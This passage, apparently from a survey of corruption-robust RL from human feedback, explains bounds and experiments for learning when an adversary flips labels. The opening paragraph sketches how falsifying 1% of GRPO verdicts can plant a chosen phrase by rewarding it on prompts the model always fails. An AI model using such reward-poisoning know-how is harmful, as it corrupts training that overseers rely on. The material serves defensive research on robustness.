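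As an illustration (not a published attack), suppose that training uses 10,000 prompts with 16 answers each, and that such an adversary may falsify 1% of the 160,000 verdicts. Random errors at this rate would give J = 0.98. The adversary can instead pick 1,600 prompts on which all 16 answers are wrong and, for each prompt, mark as right one answer that contains a certain phrase. Each of these answers gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for a right answer to a prompt that the model solves half the time. In Dr. GRPO the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives the adversary the most influence on the prompts that the model is worst at.

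Guarantees against an adversary exist for a different kind of feedback, in which people say which of two behaviours they prefer. Many language models learn from such comparisons. Under the usual model of these preferences, a person prefers the first option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is its reward minus that of the second. A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

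#### A fixed set of comparisons

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the adversary sees a finished dataset of comparisons and may rewrite a share ε of them, including the labels and the recorded behaviour. The learner first estimates the rewards from the share 1 − ε of comparisons that fit best. To find these, it starts with a rough estimate, sets aside the comparisons that are least likely under that estimate, refits the rewards to the rest, and repeats. If one option's reward is higher by 3, a flipped label has a probability of 5% and is an obvious candidate for removal. If the rewards differ by 0.1, a flipped label has a probability of 48% and will probably stay, but it contradicts the estimate only slightly.

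The learner then passes the estimated rewards to an offline method that tolerates corruption, such as the robust value iteration described earlier. When coverage is poor, many reward functions fit the data about equally well, so the learner looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

The guarantee depends on coverage. If the differences between the compared options cover every feature direction, the gap is nearly proportional to ε. If they cover only the directions in which a good policy differs from the data, the gap is of order ε^(1/4). Under another condition, which limits how hard it is to reproduce a good policy's average features from the data, the gap is of order √ε.

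The constants can be large. The first bound contains a factor of exp(2L), where L is the maximum length of an episode's feature vector. For ten steps with features of length 1, L can be √10, which makes the factor about 560. All these methods take ε as an input and require rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. The only experiments used a large grid world, and the paper names fine-tuning a language model as a challenge for future work.

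#### Comparisons that arrive during learning

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that collects comparisons while it learns. In each of K episodes, the learner acts and a person compares the result with one fixed reference episode. A strong adversary sees the true label and may then flip it. The adversary can flip at most C labels in total, and it cannot alter the transitions.

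The goal is to raise the average return of the worst share α of episodes. With α = 1 this is the ordinary expected return, and with α = 0.2 only the worst fifth of episodes counts. For known transitions and d features, the regret is at most of order

d√(K/α) + dC/α,

leaving out logarithms and a constant that reflects how sensitive people's choices are to the reward.

The method limits each label's influence with the uncertainty weighting described earlier for bandits. The learner fixes each weight before it sees the label. Corruption does more harm when the learner focuses on bad outcomes, because the false labels may fall on the few episodes that count towards its objective. With ten features, a million episodes, 1% of labels flipped and all constants set to 1, the average regret per episode is 0.11 for α = 1 and 0.52 for α = 0.2.

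The learner needs a valid upper bound on C, because it uses the bound to set the weights and to calculate how far the true rewards may lie from its estimates. As in bandits with numerical rewards, the guarantee does not hold if the bound is below C, and it weakens as the bound rises above C.

Ni and Lai tested the method in a simulation with nine possible policies and four outcomes. After 6,000 episodes with 20 flipped labels and known transitions, its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, depending on the attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for the same method without weights. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than both because it explored less. But with 80 flipped labels, the true rewards fell outside that learner's stated margins of error in all ten runs, while the margins of both robust methods contained them every time.
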